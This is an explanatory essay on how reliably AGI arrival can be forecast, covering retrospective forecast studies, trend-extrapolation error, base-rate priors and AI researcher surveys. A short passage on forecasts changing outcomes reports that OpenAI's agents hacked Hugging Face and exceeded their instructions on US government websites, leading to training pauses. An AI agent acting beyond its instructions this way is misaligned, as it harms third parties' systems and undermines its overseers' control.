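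Researchers can avoid a 25-year wait by checking forecasts made decades ago. In 2013, Fye and colleagues did this for technology forecasts, and Kott and Perconti published another retrospective study in 2018. Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins to extend the 2013 study, concentrating on long-range forecasts.

The obvious result of a retrospective study is a hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. Muehlhauser helped bring about the Mullins study, but he advises against drawing major conclusions from it, and he thinks the other retrospective studies share many of its faults.

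Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. Arguments about whether AGI already exists have the same problem.

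Scoring precise forecasts also takes judgment. In 1972 someone predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 roughly five years later. A scorer could call this either a miss or an impressive near-hit. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This method makes it possible to count near misses as approximately correct, but according to Muehlhauser it also produced some counterintuitive verdicts.

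Even an undisputed hit rate is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%, and old forecasts rarely include probabilities. Safe predictions, such as those about population growth, can also raise a report's hit rate, and without a simple baseline for comparison, nobody can tell by how much. Muehlhauser did not find the random baselines in the Fye and Mullins studies convincing. He also doubts that the original forecasters had much reason to be careful, since hardly anyone had planned to check their work.

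Lists of famous failures are no better as evidence. Tetlock recalls that 1960s reports from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, predicted permanent lunar bases and a single cure for cancer but missed the internet and the collapse of the Soviet Union. This list is a good warning against confidence, but it leaves out whatever those reports got right.

### Which kind of question AGI resembles

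Accuracy falls with distance, at a rate that depends on the subject and the forecaster. One argument for counting AGI among the more predictable subjects is its similarity to the nuclear case. A country usually needs years of work before it can test a bomb, and specialists knew which countries were doing that work. AI developers also need to invest heavily in chips and data centres, and outsiders can track that investment. Forecasters also do not have to name the year, because the 2051 question, like the nuclear ones, is about the cumulative chance over a long window.

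The comparison is weakest on feasibility. By 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so the specialists only had to judge who would be next. Nobody has the same assurance that current methods can produce AGI under a strict definition. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed speculated that the falling price of computing hardware is fairly easy to predict, while the appearance of a new technology is very difficult. Forecasting AGI is much like forecasting hardware prices if more computing power and steady refinement are enough to produce it. If it needs a fundamental breakthrough, as about half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought, experience with slow-moving trends helps little.

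The nuclear specialists were also better mainly at telling cases apart, such as giving Pakistan a higher chance than Sweden. AGI is a single case, so a forecaster has no candidates to rank and has to get the probability itself right. In the 25-year study, the average nuclear forecast was 6 percentage points too high and the average border forecast was 3 points too low. Those errors are modest, but forecasters had some idea of how common such events were because similar ones had happened before.

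In this respect AGI is closer to another question from the 1997 round, on the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Proliferation specialists put the chance over the next 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if they had been used in a war between 2007 and 2022, the specialists would have scored slightly worse than everyone else. The ranking therefore depended on a single event, as it would for forecasts of AGI by 2051.

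Doubt about long-range forecasting is not a reason to assign AGI a low probability. If nobody can do better than chance on this question, a confident "no" is as unfounded as a confident "yes". Chance doesn't supply a probability to use instead, because it depends on how many outcomes a question offers. Random guessing scored one in three in Tetlock's study only because he had specified three outcomes.

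## Why errors grow with distance

The nuclear specialists were still clearly more accurate than simple rules after 25 years, while ordinary forecasters in the IARPA tournament lost their skill after about one year. Several causes make forecasts worse with distance, and their strength varies by subject. Only one cause, the build-up of small surprises around a steady trend, has a well-tested formula.

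### Shocks around a steady trend

The cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes this pattern as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The next year's change starts from the resulting cost, so the cost does not tend to return to its earlier trend after a shock.

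A forecaster takes the average of the last *m* yearly changes and extends it. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error of a forecast *h* years ahead is

*K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*).

The *h* term comes from future shocks. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the typical error after 25 years is only five times as large as after one. The *h*²/*m* term comes from past shocks, which distorted the average and made the forecast's slope slightly wrong. A wrong slope pushes the forecast in the same direction every year, so the resulting error is 25 times as large after 25 years as after one.

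With six yearly changes to learn from, which takes seven annual figures, the formula gives:

| Forecast range | Future shocks (*h*) | Wrong slope (*h*²/6) | Total | Typical error, relative to one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5 years | 5 | 4.2 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 25 years | 25 | 104.2 | 129.2 | 10.5 |

The last column compares the square roots of the totals. If a typical shock moves the cost by 10%, the forecast is typically off by about 11% after one year and by a factor of about three after 25. By then the wrong slope accounts for four-fifths of the squared error, so a longer record reduces the error a great deal. With 33 yearly changes, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels, the 25-year error is about 6.5 times the one-year error.

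Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each past year, they fitted a trend to the five most recent changes and forecast the later years in the record, up to 20 years ahead. Across 6,391 forecasts, errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to correlation between neighbouring years. The shocks cancel less because one bad year tends to follow another. They chose the strength of this correlation to match the errors, so the resulting good fit is only partly a test.

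The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out.

Yearly shocks were roughly proportional to a technology's rate of improvement, so a technology that improved twice as fast was usually about twice as erratic. In a forecast over a given number of years, the date at which a technology will reach some target is therefore about as uncertain for a fast-improving technology as for a slow one.

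Forecasts based on trends that look separate can be wrong in the same way, which limits how well one trend can correct another. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Moore's law, which relates cost to time, with forecasts from Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that confidence should rise when independent trends agree, such as those in computing power and benchmark scores. But AI trends probably share errors too, because spending on chips drives several of them.

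### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes that the average rate of progress stays the same, but a new method can change the trend. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, while the best score has risen by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. Adding 6 points a year to the leading score of 130 in June 2024 would have given a forecast of 142 for June 2026. The best model released that month scored 162.

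Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The fourth gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. A shift like the one to reasoning models may therefore speed up some abilities but not others, and most definitions of AGI require nearly all of them.

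Even in hindsight, the change is hard to date. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 on the ECI, five months before the first reasoning model, but to October 2024 on the task horizon, a measure from the non-profit METR. The task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

A change of regime can also end rapid growth. METR's researchers described the growth of the task horizon as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits the same data, which ended in November 2025, with an S-curve that rises steeply and then levels off. The curve is steepest in June 2025. The paper also proposes a model in which the task horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic ability and one for its reasoning. As basic ability levels off,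 improvements in reasoning keep the product's growth looking roughly exponential. Once reasoning levels off too, growth stops unless researchers find something new.

Ge and colleagues offer this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and they judged the fit on the same 15 models they used to draw the curves. The ECI was still rising at its faster pace in June 2026, which counts against the single S-curve, although the ECI is a different measure. The rise is little evidence for or against the two-part model, in which the reasoning curve reaches its midpoint in June 2026 and any slowdown would appear only later.

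Forecasters usually calculate their margins of error from the existing trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends the trend by three years and forecasts a task horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. It warns that the forecast could fail if the causes of the trend change, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than this interval.

Such a change is more likely over a longer period. If new regimes arrived at random, once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one arriving would be about 10% over one year and 92% over 25 years. Several might arrive over the longer period.

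Farmer and Lafond also found breaks in their data, but judged them too small and too rare to prevent useful forecasting. That is encouraging for forecasts of something like the price of computing, but less so for forecasts of AGI if it needs a breakthrough.

### Small causes with large effects

Meteorologists cannot forecast the weather on a particular day months ahead, even though they understand the physics. Tetlock and colleagues write that tiny errors in the inputs to a weather simulation make it inaccurate within weeks. These errors multiply. If an error doubled every two days, measuring today's atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by less than a week.

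Sceptics of long-range forecasting think human affairs work the same way. Nobody can detect all the small events that might send history in a different direction, or tell whether it will return to its old course. Their opponents reply that many systems also contain forces that counteract such changes and keep some outcomes stable for years.

Competition may limit how much one company's setbacks delay AI progress. If a leading company had gone bankrupt in 2023, a rival might have made the same advances a little later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the labs it compares are within a year of each other, and probably only a few months apart. An accident at one company would therefore be unlikely to move the date of AGI by decades. A prolonged shortage of advanced chips, however, could delay all the labs at once.

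Tetlock and colleagues roughly tested how much their results depended on accidents. They rescored the nuclear forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, and then as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed. The specialists kept their lead over the generalists both times. They also rescored the border forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had become independent, which worsened the scores only slightly. But they changed a few outcomes and left the rest of history alone. If the effects of small events spread the way sceptics believe, an independent Quebec might have altered other borders too.

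The weather analogy works best for details such as which company will build AGI and in which month. Forecasting whether AGI will arrive within a long window is more like forecasting climate. July will almost certainly be warmer than January in the northern hemisphere, even though nobody knows whether it will rain on a given day next July. AGI is harder to forecast than the seasons, however, because people have seen many Julys and know why they are warm. Nor has anyone measured how fast small differences grow in AI research, so the limit of a few weeks on weather forecasts cannot be converted into a limit for AGI forecasts.

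### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops, because the people who build, fund and regulate it read forecasts, whereas an earthquake forecast has no effect on the fault. An investor who expects AGI soon may pay for more chips and bring it closer, while a government that expects the same may restrict training.

Both reactions occurred in 2026. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

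OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September. It did so hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, and it expected to need further pauses, according to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*. President Trump said that the United States would not slow down and would keep its lead over China. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access while its most powerful models train, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

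OpenAI was reacting to incidents rather than forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied more clearly on a forecast in his September essay, which urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up with what he expected AI to become. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR then found Anthropic improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR suspects that much of the speedup comes from AI helping with the research.

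This finding shows that a call to slow down, even from the head of a company, is a poor guide to how fast that company is moving. It does not rule out that the essay had some effect, since METR's review ended in late October, about six weeks after the essay appeared, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People's reactions to a forecast also make it harder to say what a correct forecast would be. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2051 would be 80% if nobody published a forecast, and that every 10 points of published probability cause enough caution to remove 5 points. A forecaster who announces 80% would then reduce the chance to 40%, and only a forecast of about 53% would still be correct after publication. In practice, nobody knows how strong the reaction will be, or even whether it will speed up AI or slow it down. Six months leaves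 little time for a new law or chip factory, but 25 years leaves time for many of both, and for later governments to reverse the laws.

### Too little practice

A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can check 365 forecasts within a year. Someone who makes a first 25-year forecast at 30 learns the result at 55, and may have time for one more. The forecaster also learns very little from that result. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the absence of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 does not show whether the yearly risk was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without nuclear war is still 28%.

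Without feedback, forecasters cannot find and correct their mistakes, and nobody can select the best long-range forecasters by their results. The Good Judgment Project selected forecasters this way, but over shorter ranges.

A single result also cannot show whether a forecaster reasoned well or made errors that cancelled out. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. The other reverses these two probabilities, so both arrive at 18%. Two forecasters could likewise give the same probability of AGI when one doubts that current methods can work and the other doubts that investors will keep funding them. Asking about each part separately would expose the disagreement, and some of those questions might be answered within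 a few years.

Researchers have found partial substitutes for practice. Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of test forecasts from old cost records by assuming that different technologies behave alike. There is no similar set of past arrivals for AGI. Tetlock and colleagues suggest training forecasters on simulated battlefields or financial markets, where results come quickly, but skill in a simulation carries over only if the real world works in a similar way. The record of AI trends is also short. Epoch AI judged its curves mainly by how well they predicted six months ahead, and a 25-year forecast reaches 50 times as far.

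### Why dates suffer more than windows

Farmer and Lafond compare solar panels with an imagined competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and, on average, gets no cheaper. Solar costs had been falling by about 10% a year, so their central forecast is that solar becomes cheaper than the competitor after 11 years. If the competitor's cost stays exactly constant, their formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after 5 years, 50% after 11, 85% after 25 and 90% after about 32. The date is uncertain by decades, but it is still fairly safe to forecast that solar will be cheaper within 25 years.

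A forecast of "within 25 years" can be right even if the forecaster misjudges the rate of change. If solar costs fell by only 5% a year, the crossing would come after 22 years instead of 11. The forecast would still be right, but one that named the exact year would be off by 11 years. At 4% a year, the crossing would take 27 years, and both forecasts would be wrong.

This protection disappears when the expected date is close to the end of the window. If the competitor had cost a twelfth as much as solar, the central forecast would put the crossing about 25 years away, and the chance of it happening within the window would be about 50%. Ruth, the invented forecaster, is in a similar position. Her median for AGI is the end of 2044, seven years before her window closes, and her uncertainty about the date is much more than seven years.

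The effect of a disturbance also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose every developer stopped work for two years at the end of 2030, and progress then continued as Ruth had expected. Her median would move from 2044 to 2046, but her probability of AGI by 2051 would fall only from 61% to 58%. If the stop were permanent, that probability would fall to the 10% she had assigned to the years through 2030. Discovering that current methods cannot produce AGI, and that nothing can replace them, would have a similar effect because it would change the forecast for every remaining year.

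The solar forecast also has a known target, the competitor's price. Nobody knows which ECI score or task horizon would correspond to AGI, or whether any would. Even a perfect forecast of those trends to 2051 would therefore leave it uncertain whether AGI will arrive by then, and when.

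## Estimating the chance from base rates

Forecasters who knew nothing about how AI works could still use base rates to estimate the probability of AGI. They would ask how often similar projects succeed and how long this one has gone without success.

If forecasters knew the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, they could calculate its chance of arriving within any period. A constant rate of 2% a year gives a 6% chance over three years and 40% over 25. A rate of 5% gives 14% and 72%, and a rate of 10% gives 27% and 93%. Someone who assumes 5% should therefore think AGI unlikely by the end of 2029 and likely by the end of 2051. Raising the rate from 2% to 10% multiplies the three-year chance by more than four, but the 25-year chance by only a little over two. Because AGI has never arrived, forecasters have to start from past failures to build it when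 they estimate the rate.

### A run of failures

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating an unknown rate from a record of successes and failures. He used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that before any observations, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For AGI, the trials are the years since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, and all have been failures.

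The rule for a run of failures follows from a game with random numbers. A computer picks *p* at random between 0 and 1. For each year it then picks another random number, and the year is a success if that number is below *p*. A run of *n* failures means that *p* is the smallest of the *n* + 1 numbers so far. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of such a run is 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, the chance of *n* + *T* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *T* + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the chance that the next *T* years all fail, given that the first *n* did. The chance of at least one success in those *T* years is what remains:

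*T* / (*n* + *T* + 1).

The years 1957 to 2026 count as 70 failures. The chance of AGI in the next 25 years is therefore 25/96, or about 26%, and the chance in the next three is 3/74, or about 4%. Each further year without AGI lowers the chance for the next year, from 1/72 in 2027 to 1/96 in 2051. The cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2097.

### Years or research effort

Far more people work on AI now than in the 1950s, so a forecaster might prefer to count researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person working for one year. Suppose the total since 1956 has always grown by 5% a year and continues to do so. In 25 years it will be 3.4 times today's total. With so many trials, the 1 in the formula makes almost no difference, and the chance of AGI by 2051 is 1 − 1/3.4, or about 70%.

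Counting research instead of years raises the estimate from 26% to 70%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. This happens because the next 25 years are about a third as long as the period since 1956 but contain 2.4 times as much research. Using a smaller unit for the same quantity has almost no effect, and counting months instead of years still gives 26%.

A third option is to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. If growth is steady, every year contains the same number of trials, and the estimate returns to 26%.

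| What counts as a trial | Chance in 3 years | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 26% |
| A researcher-year, with the total growing 5% a year | 14% | 70% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years, with the same growth | 4% | 26% |

The last two rows use the same research and differ only in the assumed returns to it. Counting researcher-years implies that the next thousand are as likely to produce AGI as the first thousand were, while counting percentage increases implies that the same chance of success requires more and more work as research accumulates. The 70 failures cannot show which assumption is right.

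### Starting with a lower chance

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to improve on Laplace's rule. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much time, research and computing power had gone into AI, and that nobody had built AGI. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036. He defined AGI as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, so the imagined desk system would be too expensive to qualify.

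Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020. But the rule also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew that in 1956. Davidson argues that a forecast that starts out this optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 years without AGI.

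He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/*N*. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next *T* years after *n* failures becomes

*T* / (*n* + *T* + *N* − 1),

which is Laplace's rule when *N* is 2. To choose *N*, he looked at four reference classes, or groups of cases that AGI arguably belongs to.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he thinks it is |
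|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

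For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful projects, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out fields that failed, his conservative estimate gives AGI only a 25% chance in its first 100 years of research, which corresponds to 1/300. The class of technologies under development in 2020 serves as a check, since giving every such project a high chance would predict far more transformative inventions per decade than anyone should expect. The conjectures have the best data, collected by AI Impacts, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

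He did not combine the four with a formula. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and calls all the arguments behind it fairly weak. Carried forward to the window ending in 2051, his formula gives:

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 25 years (1957–1981) | Chance in 2027–2051, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 96% | 26% |
| 1/50 | 34% | 17% |
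| 1/100 | 20% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 8% | 6% |
| 1/1000 | 2.4% | 2.3% |

Seventy years of failure sharply lower an estimate that starts from Laplace's optimistic assumption, but they hardly change one that starts at 1/1000, because someone who started there never expected success so soon. The missed deadlines of the 1960s and 1970s are therefore a poor argument for putting AGI at 2% today. In this model, a figure that low comes almost entirely from having thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

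Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, 50 failures could reduce it to 1/105, 1/150 or 1/600, depending on how firmly the forecaster held the original figure. Davidson prefers something near 1/150. If the yearly chance were 1%, 50 failures in a row would have a 60% chance of happening, so they hardly justify cutting the estimate to 1/600.

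### The effect of his units

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 is 4% when he treats calendar years as trials, 8% when he counts research instead, and 15% when he counts the computing power used to train the largest AI systems.

He counts both in 1% increases. If he counted single researcher-years instead, and research grew 5% a year, the yearly chance of AGI would settle at 4.8% and stay there, even after a thousand years of failure. He thinks that much failure should make anyone more pessimistic.

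Counting trials by percentage increases instead of calendar years still raises his estimate, because AI is growing unusually fast. He sets the first-trial probability so that both methods give the same answer for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. He puts AI's growth at about 11%, which fits more trials into each year, and computing power was growing even faster.

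His final estimate combines these versions. The central case gives 30% of the initial weight to each unit and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Versions that gave a higher probability to AGI by 2020 then lose more weight.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
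| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

His central figure for 2051 is therefore between 8% and 20%. The high case also mostly counts from 2000 instead of 1956, which leaves out 44 years of failure.

### Disputes over the inputs

Open Philanthropy published academic reviews alongside the forecasting report. The economist Robin Hanson begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their key assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them, so that readers have to search for them. In the forecasting report, the assumptions matter much more than the mathematics, and the choice of reference class is among the hardest to defend.

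The reviewers suggested several other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, and the gap between the first idea for a machine and a working version, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson was not sure what probabilities these would produce, but a forecaster who grouped AGI with immortality would presumably arrive at a probability near zero. This is an example of the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data do not determine which one to use. Averaging over several classes, as he recommends, makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but someone still has to choose the weights.

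The start date is just as debatable. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. With only 26 failures to count, Laplace's rule would then give 48% by 2051. Someone could also argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would bring the estimate below 1%. Davidson replies that ancient years should count for less because they saw much less technological progress than modern ones. On his three measures, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only about 140 to 220 modern years, which would put Laplace's estimate at 8% to 11%. The start date hardly matters if the first-trial probability is 1/300, since moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the 25-year chance only from 6.3% to 7.1%.

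Other critics reject the idea of trials. One reader, commenting on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, calls the method useless because no clear-cut event counts as a first trial. Davidson replies that the method does not need trials. A forecaster can instead spread probability directly over the total time, research or computing power that AGI will require, and get the same results.

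However, AGI may need several separate advances. Davidson found that models with many steps give a much lower chance of early success, but after about 50 years their estimates are within a factor of two of his simple model's. That result assumes the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. If three independent problems had all remained unsolved since 1956, Laplace's rule would give each a 26% chance of being solved by 2051, and less than a 2% chance that all three would be. The problems are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since solving one will often help with the others.

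### Evidence the method leaves out

The imagined person in isolation never hears what AI can do, so a year in which AI learns to write software counts the same as a year with no advances, provided the inputs are the same. Davidson calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would be left. The years he added as failures turned out to include the release of ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, but the calculation would have been the same without them.

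Estimates from base rates are not very sensitive to the definition of AGI. Making the test for AGI slightly harder might not change any of the judgements about reference classes, even though it could take years longer for a system to pass.

One of the academic reviewers also objected to reducing so much uncertainty to a single probability. People give heads a 50% chance whether they know a coin is fair or know nothing about its bias, but they might reasonably bet differently in the two cases. The reviewer would have kept several weighted probability distributions and chosen actions that limit regret if a less favoured one proves right.

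Davidson accepts that his model excludes what many people consider the most important evidence. He intends the result as a prior, a starting point to adjust using other evidence. In 2021 he thought the gap between existing systems and AGI should lower the estimate for the next few years, while expert surveys and models of computing power should raise it for the coming decades. Forecasters who make such adjustments have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, the 15% estimate based on computing power already includes the rapid growth in that power, so they should not raise it again because of that growth.

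The starting probability still matters after strong evidence has come in. Ruth, the invented forecaster, gives AGI a 61% chance by 2051. By Bayes' theorem, moving from Laplace's 26% to 61% takes evidence that is 4.4 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it will not. If she had started at 6%, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300, that ratio would have to be 23. A forecaster who had counted researcher-years and started at 70% would need evidence against AGI by 2051 to come down to 61%.

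## Surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms

People who build or study AI systems can consider what those systems can do, which Davidson's base rates left out. Several groups now collect their views regularly. The dates these groups publish depend on what the participants believe and on how the organisers word the questions and combine the answers.

### How thousands of answers become one date

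The longest series of surveys of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace has led four. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of these, 2,778 (15%) took part (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

To keep the survey short, the team gave each participant a random subset of the questions. A group of 1,714 answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and a separate group of 774 answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

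Both questions came in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, participants said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each participant supplied three points on a curve of probability against time.

The team then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of probability curve, to each person's answers. For someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, a close fit reaches 10% after about 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after about 53.

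Finally, the team averaged the curves year by year. If three people give HLMI a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being feasible by 2047, the average for 2047 is 50%. The headline date is the year the average reaches 50%. In the 2023 round, the HLMI average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

| Round answered in | HLMI, 50% date | Years ahead | FAOL, 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
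| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives the HLMI date used here for 2022, and the later journal paper gives 2060. The dates for the latest round come from Portfolio (2026). AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, but the participants had seen none of the AI models released in 2025 or 2026 when they answered.

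The HLMI date moved most between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts' expansion of its invitation list from two conferences to six venues does not explain the change, because participants from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample.

The researchers' expectations for more specific achievements moved much less. Both rounds covered 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. On average, the 50% date for these tasks moved one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

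Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when human-level AI would arrive, and the overall median was 2040. The definition and participants differed from those of AI Impacts, so the two surveys don't form a single series. Still, the typical answer was nearly the same in 2012 and 2024, though it was much later in 2016.

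### The effect of the wording

In the 2023 round, participants who answered the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who answered the fixed-years form put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023.

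Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the answers behind these figures. The middle answer for each question about HLMI was:

| Form | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Drawing straight lines between these points gives a rough chance of HLMI by the end of 2051, 28 years after that survey, of about 60% in the fixed-probabilities form and about 40% in the fixed-years form. The typical AI researcher therefore seems to think HLMI more likely than not by then only when asked in the fixed-probabilities form.

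The numbers in a question may act as hints. Someone asked to name a year for a 90% chance may think the survey's organisers expect a year within reach, while someone who sees "40 years" may take it as a natural time to be undecided. AI Impacts' headline date combines the two forms, so it lies between two answers that few participants in either group would have given.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is even larger, at 69 years in the 2023 round and 56 in the latest. FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but the forecasts place it decades after. Different people answered the two questions, so no participant had to notice the contradiction.

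Grace and colleagues suggest two possible causes. First, only the HLMI participants had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Second, the FAOL participants began by estimating when machines could fully automate four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

The assumption about disruption probably explains little of the gap. For it to add more than 50 years, researchers would have to think that a war or some other disaster was very likely to stop AI research for decades. The exercise about jobs seems a better explanation. Someone who has just spent a minute thinking about surgery, and another minute looking for the hardest job to automate, is likely to see more obstacles than someone who has read a single sentence about "every task". If so, the FAOL answers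 may be more considered, but concentrating on the hardest job may also make people too pessimistic.

The researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the direct forecast of 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives some support to the earlier date, but each estimate covers only one area, and a machine could reach human level in several areas without being able to do every task.

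### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski argues that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are similar enough to treat as two wordings of one question. He gave the two sets of 2023 answers equal weight and combined them into a single forecast of a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Adamczewski made two other changes. AI Impacts' gamma curves can match two of a participant's three answers exactly, but usually not all three. In one bad case, a participant had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He used more flexible curves that match all three answers. This barely changed the overall result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

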